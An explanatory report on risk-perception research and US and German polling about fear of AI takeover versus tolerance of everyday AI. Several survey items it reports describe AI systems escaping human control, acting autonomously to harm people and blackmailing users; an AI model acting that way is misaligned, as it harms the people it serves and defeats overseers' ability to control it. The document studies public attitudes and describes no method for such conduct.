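# Public fear of AI takeover and tolerance of everyday AI

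## How researchers explain which risks frighten people

Many people tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. People also use AI every day in maps, search engines, online shops and phones, mostly without objecting.

Risk perception research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers, examined mismatches like this long before AI. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) point out in *What makes risk acceptable?* that cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. The field took shape in the United States in the 1970s, when low accident statistics were failing to reassure the public about nuclear plants. Specialists in risk assessment usually treat a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, Clahsen, van Kamp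 and colleagues (2018) contrast this with what psychologists found when they questioned laypeople, who often also gave heavy weight to other qualities of a hazard, such as whether people chose the exposure and whether they could picture a disaster.

### What people put up with and what they say they accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of the engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out from behaviour alone how safe is safe enough. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science*, he assumed that a society reaches a rough balance between an activity's risks and benefits through long trial and error. If so, accident records and spending figures show how much risk people accept. Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and the use of electric power. He compared these with the benefits,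 which he measured by what participants spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes.

Accepted risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk if the benefit doubled. Starr's better-known result is that, at equal benefit, people seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater when exposure was voluntary, as in skiing, than when it was involuntary, as with the power supply.

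The method has an obvious weakness. It treats whatever people put up with as something they have agreed to. Someone who drives to work because no bus runs has not endorsed the death rate on the roads, and may not know it. (The same caution applies to AI: a person can use a product, or fail to resist it, without approving of it.)

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues took the more direct route and asked. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group that they described as "generally liberal, environmentally minded". The participants worked through 30 activities and technologies, among them bicycles, smoking, surgery, handguns, food colouring, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some ranked the items by their benefit to society, others by the risk of dying. They gave the lowest item a 10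 and scaled the rest against it, so that a 20 meant twice as beneficial or twice as risky. Then everyone judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it ought to change. Last came nine seven-point scales, one for each quality that might make a risk feel serious:

1. Voluntariness: whether people take on the risk by choice.
2. Immediacy: whether death or injury comes at once or later.
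3. Knowledge among those exposed: how precisely they know the risk.
4. Scientific knowledge: how precisely science knows it.
5. Control: whether personal skill or diligence can prevent death or serious injury.
6. Newness: whether the risk is novel or old and familiar.
7. Chronic or catastrophic: whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once.
8. Common or dread: whether people have learned to live with it calmly or feel a gut-level dread.
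9. Severity: how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales so that researchers can find which qualities make a risk feel serious.

In half of the judgments in 1978, participants wanted an item to be safer. In another 40% they considered the present risk acceptable, and in 10% they would have accepted more. This group therefore did not think society had reached the balance that Starr assumed. Their answers fit his view of benefits better, since the risk levels they would accept were higher for more beneficial items, though the correlations were modest, at 0.42 and 0.31 in the two halves of the group (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

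Whether people choose to face a hazard barely predicted how risky the Oregon group thought it was. Voluntariness had a correlation of 0.08 with perceived risk, compared with 0.64 for dread. This does not directly contradict Starr's finding, which concerned the risk people accept rather than the risk they perceive.

### From nine scales to two dimensions

Several of the nine scales overlap. People exposed to a new hazard usually know little about it, so an analyst who treated newness and ignorance as separate reasons for fear would count much of the same thing twice. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that finds a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 with 75 US residents recruited through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, and their figures let readers follow the technique step by step.

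The analyst first averages all participants' ratings for each hazard on each scale, which produces a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. Nuclear power averaged 5.97 on the scale from chronic to catastrophic and 5.28 on dread. Bicycles averaged 2.33 and 1.61 on the same scales.

Researchers then correlate the columns with one another across the 30 hazards. Hazards that are unfamiliar to the people exposed to them also tend to be poorly known to science (a correlation of 0.85) and new (0.86, with the scale reversed so that high means new). Dreaded hazards tend to be fatal (0.75), to kill many people at once (0.68) and to be beyond personal control (0.70). The links between these two clusters are weak. For instance, the correlation between dread and newness is only 0.19.

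A computer then finds the weighted combination of the nine scales that accounts for the most variation, and then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. These combinations are called factors, and a scale's correlation with a factor is called its loading. Dread, for example, loads 0.90 on one factor and −0.20 on the other. The sum of a factor's nine squared loadings is the amount of variance it accounts for. In the 2013 data the sums are 4.23 and 3.31 out of a total of nine, one unit for each scale, so the factors account for 47% and 37% of the variance. A third factor would have added only 6%, so the analysis can stop at two.

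Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load highly on it. Fischhoff and colleagues called theirs "Technological Risk" and "Severity"; later researchers settled on unknown risk and dread risk. Dread risk is the degree to which a hazard feels catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and frightening. Unknown risk is the degree to which it feels new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood.

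Studies repeatedly find the factors dread risk and unknown risk, but the characteristics grouped under each vary somewhat. In 1978 the technological factor accounted for 59% of the variance and the severity factor for 21%, a much more uneven split than in 2013. The dread scale loaded about equally on both factors, at 0.67 and 0.60. Voluntariness belonged entirely to the technological factor in 1978 but was divided evenly between the two in 2013. Clahsen and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found a further factor, the number of people exposed. Dread risk and unknown risk are best treated as useful summaries of a pattern in people's answers, with some overlap between them.

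An example with invented ratings shows how a hazard gets its place. Suppose a group has rated an old dam above a town, a household ladder and a newly approved sweetener on six of the scales, where 7 is always the more alarming end.

| Hazard (invented ratings) | Dread | Kills many at once | Beyond personal control | New | Unknown to the exposed | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dam | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
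| Ladder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New sweetener | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

We subtract 4, the midpoint, from each rating, so that zero means neither alarming nor reassuring. We then multiply each result by the scale's loading and add the products. With the real loadings from 2013, the dam's dread score is (2 × 0.90) + (3 × 0.85) + (2 × 0.88) = 6.11. Its unknown score is (−2 × 0.88) + (−1 × 0.98) + (−3 × 0.83) = −5.23. The same calculation gives the ladder −7.01 on dread and −7.09 on the unknown, and the sweetener −2.60 and 6.26. On a chart with dread increasing from left to right and the unknown from bottom to top, the dam is at the lower right, the ladder at the lower left and the sweetener at the upper left. Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues (2022), in *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, used weighted sums of this kind to chart the dangers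 of phosphate mining.

### The map and the wish for regulation

Paul Slovic published the best-known chart of this type, which covers 81 hazards, in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987). Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste are in the upper right, high on both dread and the unknown. Bicycles, downhill skiing and home swimming pools are in the lower left, where people know the danger, mostly choose it, and are killed one at a time. Commercial flying and large dams are dreaded but familiar. Hardly anyone dreads microwave ovens or caffeine, but people suspect that their effects may be slow or poorly understood.

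Slovic found that dread mattered most in how people judged a hazard. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Risk assessment experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths and depended little on dread. The experts ranked nuclear power 20th for risk out of 30 items, while the League members ranked it first.

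The 2013 replication supports part of this. People ranked the 30 hazards by risk in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier (a rank correlation of 0.83), and dread still went with higher perceived risk. Unknown risk, however, went with lower perceived risk. Handguns, smoking and firefighting, whose dangers are familiar, scored near the top for risk. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk, though people still rated it as extremely catastrophic. Unfamiliarity alone does not frighten people, at least for the hazards on this list, most of which are old.

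The link between fear and the demand for action held up less well. The questionnaire told participants that an unacceptably high risk should bring "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so the risk reduction they asked for is a reasonable measure of how much they wanted regulation. In 1978, participants wanted larger reductions for items they saw as riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero in a comparison of 30 items. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but on average were willing to leave them about as risky as they were, while they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer.

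This result is weak evidence. The same participants also wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer, which is hard to take at face value, and with only 75 participants, a few extreme answers can move an average. An average near "leave it as it is" can also come from two groups with opposing views, as is likely for handguns in the United States. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that acceptance generally rose because many of the 30 risks had fallen since 1978, partly because governments had regulated them. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a demand for regulation from a fear score alone, since people can think something very dangerous and still not ask for it to change.

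### One feeling behind two judgments

The psychometric studies leave open how dread, a feeling, enters a judgment that is supposed to be about the chance of dying. Slovic and several co-authors proposed that it does so through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risk and benefit from one overall feeling, so that what seems useful also seems safe. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, use "affect" to mean the sense of goodness or badness that comes with an image or an idea. It arrives quickly and automatically, and a person need not be conscious of it. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* argues that this is a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because consulting a ready impression is easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when the decision is complex or the person is short of mental resources.

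The idea explains why people tend to rate specific hazards low on risk when they rate them high on benefit. This pattern would otherwise be odd, because risk and benefit need not be opposites. If anything, one would expect dangerous technologies to be useful, since people would have little reason to keep a technology that was both dangerous and useless.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), ran two experiments to test why people see risk and benefit as opposed. In the first, they put participants under time pressure, which should weaken the opposition if it came from careful thought but strengthen it if it came from a feeling, because people in a hurry have less else to go on. The opposition grew stronger. In the other experiment, they gave participants information meant to make an item look better or worse overall. The items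 were nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, according to the data record for *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic et al., 2009). Information about an item's benefits changed judgments of its risks, and information about its risks changed judgments of its benefits. For example, people who read that a technology had large benefits came to think it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its safety.

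Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment in two larger studies with a stricter analysis. The original had found a correlation of −0.74 between changes in perceived risk and changes in perceived benefit, with a wide margin of error (−0.92 to −0.30). The replication again found a strong negative relation across three technologies. However, telling people that a technology had low benefits did not make them think it riskier, so there is better evidence that usefulness can make a technology seem safer than that uselessness makes it seem more dangerous.

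Neither the 1978 psychometric study nor its 2013 replication found any relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 items. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, but the psychometric studies had a different design. They compared average ratings from two separate groups, telling one to judge risk and ignore benefit, and the other to judge benefit and ignore risk. Because no participant made both judgments, one person's feeling could not influence both, as the affect heuristic claims it does.

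### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, built the most persistent criticism of the psychometric paradigm on the fact that its maps plot group means rather than individual ratings. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he called the psychometric model probably the leading contender in the field, but wrote that it explains only around 20% of the variance in individual people's ratings. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* repeats that figure and adds that the model explains even less, perhaps 15%, of the variance in people's tolerance of a risk or their demand to reduce it.

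In the 2013 replication, two factors accounted for 60% of the variation between the 30 hazards' average scores for perceived risk, and this is the figure to compare with Sjöberg's 20%. The replication's 84% measures how well the two factors summarise the nine scales and does not concern perceived risk. Alrawad and colleagues report a similar pair of figures from 345 mineworkers in Jordan and Egypt. Two factors captured 73.5% of the variance in the averaged characteristics of eight workplace hazards, while in the individual answers the best predictors explained a little over 35% of perceived risk. These percentages also measure different things, so averaging alone does not explain the gap between them.

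Averaging risk ratings across people greatly increases the share of the variance that dread explains. Suppose 20% of the variance in each person's ratings comes from how dreadful a hazard generally seems, and the other 80% is personal and unrelated from one person to the next. Averaging 76 people's ratings leaves the shared part at 20 units but shrinks the personal part to 80/76, or about 1 unit, because personal differences largely cancel out. Dread then accounts for 20 parts in 21, or 95%, even though no one's ratings have changed. Real personal differences are not fully independent, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a model can still fit the averages very well and predict individuals poorly.

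Sjöberg also thought that the paradigm had picked the wrong qualities. Adding a factor for how "unnatural" a risk seems, for instance as tampering with nature, improved the model considerably. The Times Higher Education article attributes most of the opposition to nuclear waste sites to this quality, ahead of newness or dread. Sjöberg proposed an alternative model based on attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk, and specific fear. By his account, it explains well over 30–40% of the variance. That is a real gain, but some of it arises because fearing a thing is very close to judging it risky. Using one to predict the other doesn't explain where the fear came from.

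*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* also argues that almost all of the many successful replications used the same misleading method, so their number proves nothing about its validity. The 2013 study is open to this criticism. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that averaged data lose detail about individuals and probably make each person's judgments look more consistent than they are.

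Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) give the best reply in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. They grant that averaging inflates the results, but point out that most of the studies that stopped averaging also changed the question. The original researchers asked why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, a difference between hazards. Most later researchers asked why one person rates nuclear power as riskier than another person does, a difference between people. A theory built for the first question may do badly on the second without being wrong, and a fall in explained variance cannot be attributed to averaging when the method and the question changed together. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) then addressed the harder question directly and reported that the classic factors explain individual participants better than researchers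 had supposed.

AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power over people. Averaged ratings are well suited to explaining why it alarms a public that is at ease with AI in a map app, because that question compares how the same population sees two hazards. They are a much poorer guide to which people will worry, or to what any one of them will do about it.

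## What polls show about takeover and about AI in daily life

Two American polls from September 2026 found widespread fear of an AI catastrophe. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These groups total 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

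Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Other American polls have produced much lower totals. YouGov, which surveys volunteers from its own online panel, found in June 2025 that 43% of 1,112 adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, 2025). In a YouGov survey for Yahoo in late October 2025, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "will destroy humanity" (Android Central, *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*). The magazine The Argument found in mid-2026 that only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely (Jain, *25% of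 voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The lowest figure comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 survey of 1,128 adult citizens. Respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked robots or AI.

| Poll of Americans | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
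| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Yahoo, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 43% | YouGov |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
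| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% | YouGov |

### Why the totals differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the level of risk that the pollster or headline writer chooses as a cutoff. The same set of answers to the Politico poll shows that 17% of people thought destruction almost certain, 37% saw at least a significant risk and 63% saw at least a moderate one.

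The questions also measure different things. Someone who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5% can reasonably call the risk moderate and be very concerned about it, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The same person should say no when asked whether extinction is likely. Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, because "could potentially threaten" requires only that a threat be possible.

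The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will report how much they worry, which depends on how likely they think the event is. Others will rate how bad it would be, and almost everyone thinks human extinction would be bad. A poll total combines the two groups in unknown proportions.

Sometimes more people choose "likely" than "concerned". Yahoo's 53% for "likely" is ten points above YouGov's 43% for "concerned" four months earlier. One possible reason is that Yahoo's statement set no deadline. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 51% of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next millennium, from any cause. People can believe that without worrying about it.

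Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose between dangers. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, which allowed only three picks, 16% picked AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Someone who takes the danger from AI seriously may have used all three picks on other dangers, so the 16% measures how AI ranks against them and is compatible with much wider concern.

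Fewer still bring up catastrophe unprompted. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports answers to an open-ended question about AI. About 10% said they were afraid or that AI was dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. Another 3% mentioned its potential for abuse, and 1% mentioned fears from science fiction.

Naming a danger seems to make people more concerned about it. In YouGov's 2026 survey *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In the 2023 survey, about 70% were concerned that nuclear weapons, which are a technology, would do so. The surveys are three years apart, but fear of nuclear war is unlikely to have fallen that much. More probably, people respond to the specific danger a question names and don't think through everything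 a vague phrase might cover. If so, people will report more fear of AI when a question names it than they ordinarily feel.

### Wording or date

The polls in the table also come from different months, so part of the spread might reflect growing public fear. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Separating the effects of wording and date requires comparing polls that used the same wording on different dates, and polls that used different wording on the same date.

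Most surveys of American attitudes to AI capture a single moment, as Our World in Data points out, and few pollsters have repeated a question for long enough to show a trend. YouGov is an exception. It has repeatedly asked US adults how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ..." (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 respondents chose one of the two most concerned answers. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in June 2025.

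That is no net change in 19 months, and the dip in between may be partly noise. YouGov puts the margin of error for the June survey at about 4 points. If the March survey had a similar margin, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, just under the observed difference of 6 points.

By 2026 the answers had moved, though only on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a rise from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a third of the public, their 19 points add roughly 6 to the national total. Date therefore matters, but an effect of that size accounts for only a small part of a spread from 16% to 73%. (Politico's poll found a milder divide. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared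 with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to say "almost certain".)

Wording makes a large difference even between polls taken at about the same time. Politico's and Quinnipiac's totals, taken within one month, are ten points apart. The Argument's poll found about half as many people calling extinction likely as Yahoo's had seven months earlier, so growing fear cannot explain that difference. One of these two polls sampled registered voters and the other sampled all adults, which may explain part of it.

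Nobody can fully separate the two effects for September 2026. Both polls followed a burst of public warnings from people inside the AI industry, and neither pollster has published an earlier result for the same question. The totals may be several points higher than they would have been in the spring. The safest reading is that a majority of Americans consider an AI catastrophe a real possibility and a much smaller group, perhaps one in six, considers it close to certain.

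### Misuse and autonomous AI

None of these questions specifies how AI would end humanity. People can truthfully say that AI threatens human survival whether they picture an AI takeover or a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus. The poll statement closest to takeover is in Yahoo's survey, where 63% thought AI likely to become so advanced "that humans won't be able to control it anymore". That is ten points more than the share who thought it would destroy humanity, so some people evidently expect humanity to survive losing control of AI.

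In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (systems that act on their own) doing the harm. 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and 52% were more worried about misuse of AI than about autonomous agents. At least 25% of adults (73 + 52 − 100) must therefore be in both groups, which is about a third of those concerned about survival. Another 33% of adults were more worried about autonomous agents. Even if all of them were also concerned about survival, they would make up only 45% of the concerned group (33 of 73 points), so fewer than half of the people concerned about human survival have rogue AI as their main worry.

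Because the question forced a choice, 33% is the share of Americans who put autonomous AI first, not the share who worry about it. In a CBS News poll from the same month, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although this was not the most common worry (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

Large majorities also worry about other specific harms. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 US adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. Of these, 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems and 65% feared significant job losses, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). People already know these dangers from the news, and AI makes them worse.

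A figure from the advocacy group Demand Progress deserves less weight because of how the question was worded. In the group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 US adults in September 2025 whether AI could be put to dangerous use in the next few years. The question gave examples, including biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. About 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Since the question gave these examples and asked only whether such uses *could* happen, it is more surprising that over a third did not agree.

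### Unease about AI in daily life

Polls show less contentment with AI in daily life than we would expect if people dreaded takeover but were happy with everyday AI. The longest series is from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026 it asked 3,488 adults from a standing panel whose members it recruits at random, so this is a probability sample, unlike YouGov's volunteers. The results are in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

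| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The national figure has hardly changed since, but only because age groups moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

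Quinnipiac asked more bluntly whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September 2026, 53% of Americans expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 13% had no opinion. The results in March were similar.

Here too, the share of people with a negative view depends on which answers a survey offers. When there is no middle answer, people tend to pick a side. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from late February to early March 2026, 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse, according to The Washington Times (2026). YouGov's August 2025 survey included the option that benefits and drawbacks were about equal. 20% chose it, and only 36% said the drawbacks were greater. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in 2026 Bentley University and the polling company Gallup found nearly four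 in ten Americans saying AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) describes this as a cooling of attitudes after two years of improvement.

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 46% expected negative effects on society and 31% expected positive ones. For their own lives, 28% expected negative effects, 31% expected positive ones, and 28% expected neither. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, only 19% thought the same about their own lives.

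YouGov's 28% seems hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 53%, especially since Quinnipiac published a figure close to its 53% in the same week as YouGov's survey. The middle answer explains part of the difference. Among respondents who took a side, 47% in YouGov's survey expected negative effects on their own lives, compared with 61% in Quinnipiac's September poll. The remaining 14 points may come from differences between the samples, or from the phrase "more harm than good", which brings harm to mind first. A Pew result falls between the two. According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 43% of Pew's respondents believed that increased use of AI would harm them personally, nearly 20 points more than the share who expected to benefit.

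None of the questions quoted so far is specifically about embedded AI. This is AI built into ordinary products and services, such as navigation, feeds, search summaries and smart speakers, often without the user noticing. People who tell Pew they are concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of work. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021.

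YouGov's August 2025 survey asked about AI's impact so far on different parts of life. On the ease and convenience of daily activities, 41% saw a positive impact, 24% a negative one and 21% no real impact. On job security, 12% saw a positive impact and 58% a negative one, and on American society in general, 24% saw a positive impact and 44% a negative one. This is some indirect evidence that people like what AI does for them in small matters even though "AI in daily life" worries them as a topic. But only a third of respondents to the October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos thought that AI would simplify everyday tasks.

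### Outside the United States

Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. The American and British publics may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's impacts, though results vary between surveys and many respondents express both feelings.

The review warns against applying American and British findings to other countries. It concentrates on North America and Europe and describes the Global South as starkly underrepresented in available surveys. The database behind part of the work holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, the latest from 2023, so it predates most of the American polls described here.

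General optimism about AI in China or India does not show how people there would answer a question about extinction. They might be relaxed about both takeover and daily use, which would leave no mismatch to explain. Or they might fear takeover but welcome everyday AI, which would be a purer case of the mismatch than the American one. The review also found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can be more worried about particular risks, so a favourable overall attitude is a poor guide to what someone fears.

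### How large the gap is

Whether the polls show more fear of catastrophe than unease about AI in daily life depends on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned about human survival, while 53% chose "more harm than good" for AI in daily life. But "somewhat concerned" is a much easier answer to give than "more harm than good", and only 38% were very concerned, 15 points below the daily-life figure. Comparing Politico's poll with Pew's shows the same reversal. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, more than the 52% in Pew's who were concerned about daily life, but only 37% saw at least a significant risk.

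Quinnipiac's totals allow a firmer estimate because the same people answered both questions. The two attitudes conflict in people who are concerned about human survival but expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life. Since 73% of American adults held the first view and 34% the second, at least 7% must hold both (73 + 34 − 100), and at most 34% can. By the same arithmetic, at least 26% are concerned about survival and also expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, so their answers are consistent.

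A minority of Americans are more uneasy about an AI catastrophe than about everyday AI, but many others show no such gap. Most are uneasy about a catastrophe, and about half are uneasy about the everyday technology too. Their attitudes contrast more sharply with what they do. Dreksler and colleagues note that what people think about a thing differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. In an Ipsos poll from early 2026, which RealClearPolling also reports, 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future.

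Polls suggest that unease about AI doesn't keep people from using it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026 half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it daily. In a 2023 YouGov survey, users were more fearful than non-users. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were a more unusual group at the time, and the higher figure may reflect who they were more than anything they learned from the tools. Regular users have since been more optimistic than others about AI's effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that they expected the effect to be positive, and 27% expected it to be negative.

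## Where AI falls on the scales of dread and the unknown

According to the psychometric account, people fear an AI takeover because it is high in dread risk and unknown risk, and they are relaxed about a map app because it is low in both. The direct test would have the same people rate takeover and the app on all nine of the 1978 scales. Two research groups have run parts of that test. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany collected ratings of both catastrophic and everyday AI, but only for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Researchers at the University of Trieste in Italy used the dread and unknown scales, but applied them to tools like ChatGPT and did not include takeover.

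### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report the German ratings in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,354 adults from an online panel that resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region, and kept the 1,100 who finished, passed an attention check and did not rush. The sample is not a probability sample, and the ratings are from 2024 or earlier, before the public warnings of September 2026.

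The researchers wrote 71 statements that complete the phrase "In 10 years, AI …", from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 of them chosen at random, so about 230 people rated each statement. They judged how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers call this last judgment value. The scales had six points and no neutral middle, and the researchers converted the answers so that averages can range from −100 to +100.

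Participants found most of these futures risky (34.7 on average) and more bad than good (−19.7). Only three statements averaged below zero on risk.

| In 10 years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Value | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 | 67.7 |
| supervises our private life | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 | 55.6 |
| determines warfare | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 | 23.8 |
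| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 | 18.1 |
| controls what messages we receive | 56.4 | −18.2 | −40.7 | 51.9 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 | −19.8 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 | 68.9 |
| helps me with my tasks | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 39.4 |
| talks with elderly people in care | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| makes valuable art that people buy and sell | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 | 14.8 |
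| is humorous | −22.5 | −6.9 | 9.6 | −18.0 |

Loss of control ranks eighth of the 71 for risk. AI as a helper ranks fourth from the bottom, 55 points lower, so the contrast between takeover and everyday assistance appears when one population rates both on the same scale. When participants had to name a single priority for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency, the next most common answer.

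It is stranger that "destroys humanity" ranks only 28th for risk, below AI that decides on hiring and firing (58.0), since the destruction of humanity would almost certainly kill the participants too. This may be partly because participants were not told to assume the event would happen when they rated its risk, so they could rate it low because they thought it unlikely. But they were told to assume it when they rated its value, and they still rated the end of humanity as less bad than AI supervising their private life. The value rating for "destroys humanity", −43.4, corresponds to an average answer of about 2.4 on the original scale, where 1 is the most negative.

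Few people who stopped to think would have answered that way. Half of the participants finished the questionnaire, which included 75 ratings of scenarios, in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as heuristic evaluations. Some participants probably gave their general feeling about AI, and others may have refused to take the statement seriously. The ratings capture quick reactions fairly well, but they are a poor measure of how bad people think extinction would be.

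Statements resembling embedded AI received very different scores. AI that "controls what messages we receive", which is roughly what a social media feed does, scored within a point of loss of control on risk. AI that "determines our leisure time activities" scored 18.4, and AI that "controls our search for partners", much as a dating app does, scored 21.2. None of these statements includes a product name, and "controls" is a harsher word than app users would normally choose. Even so, the scores show that Germans do not see all everyday AI as harmless.

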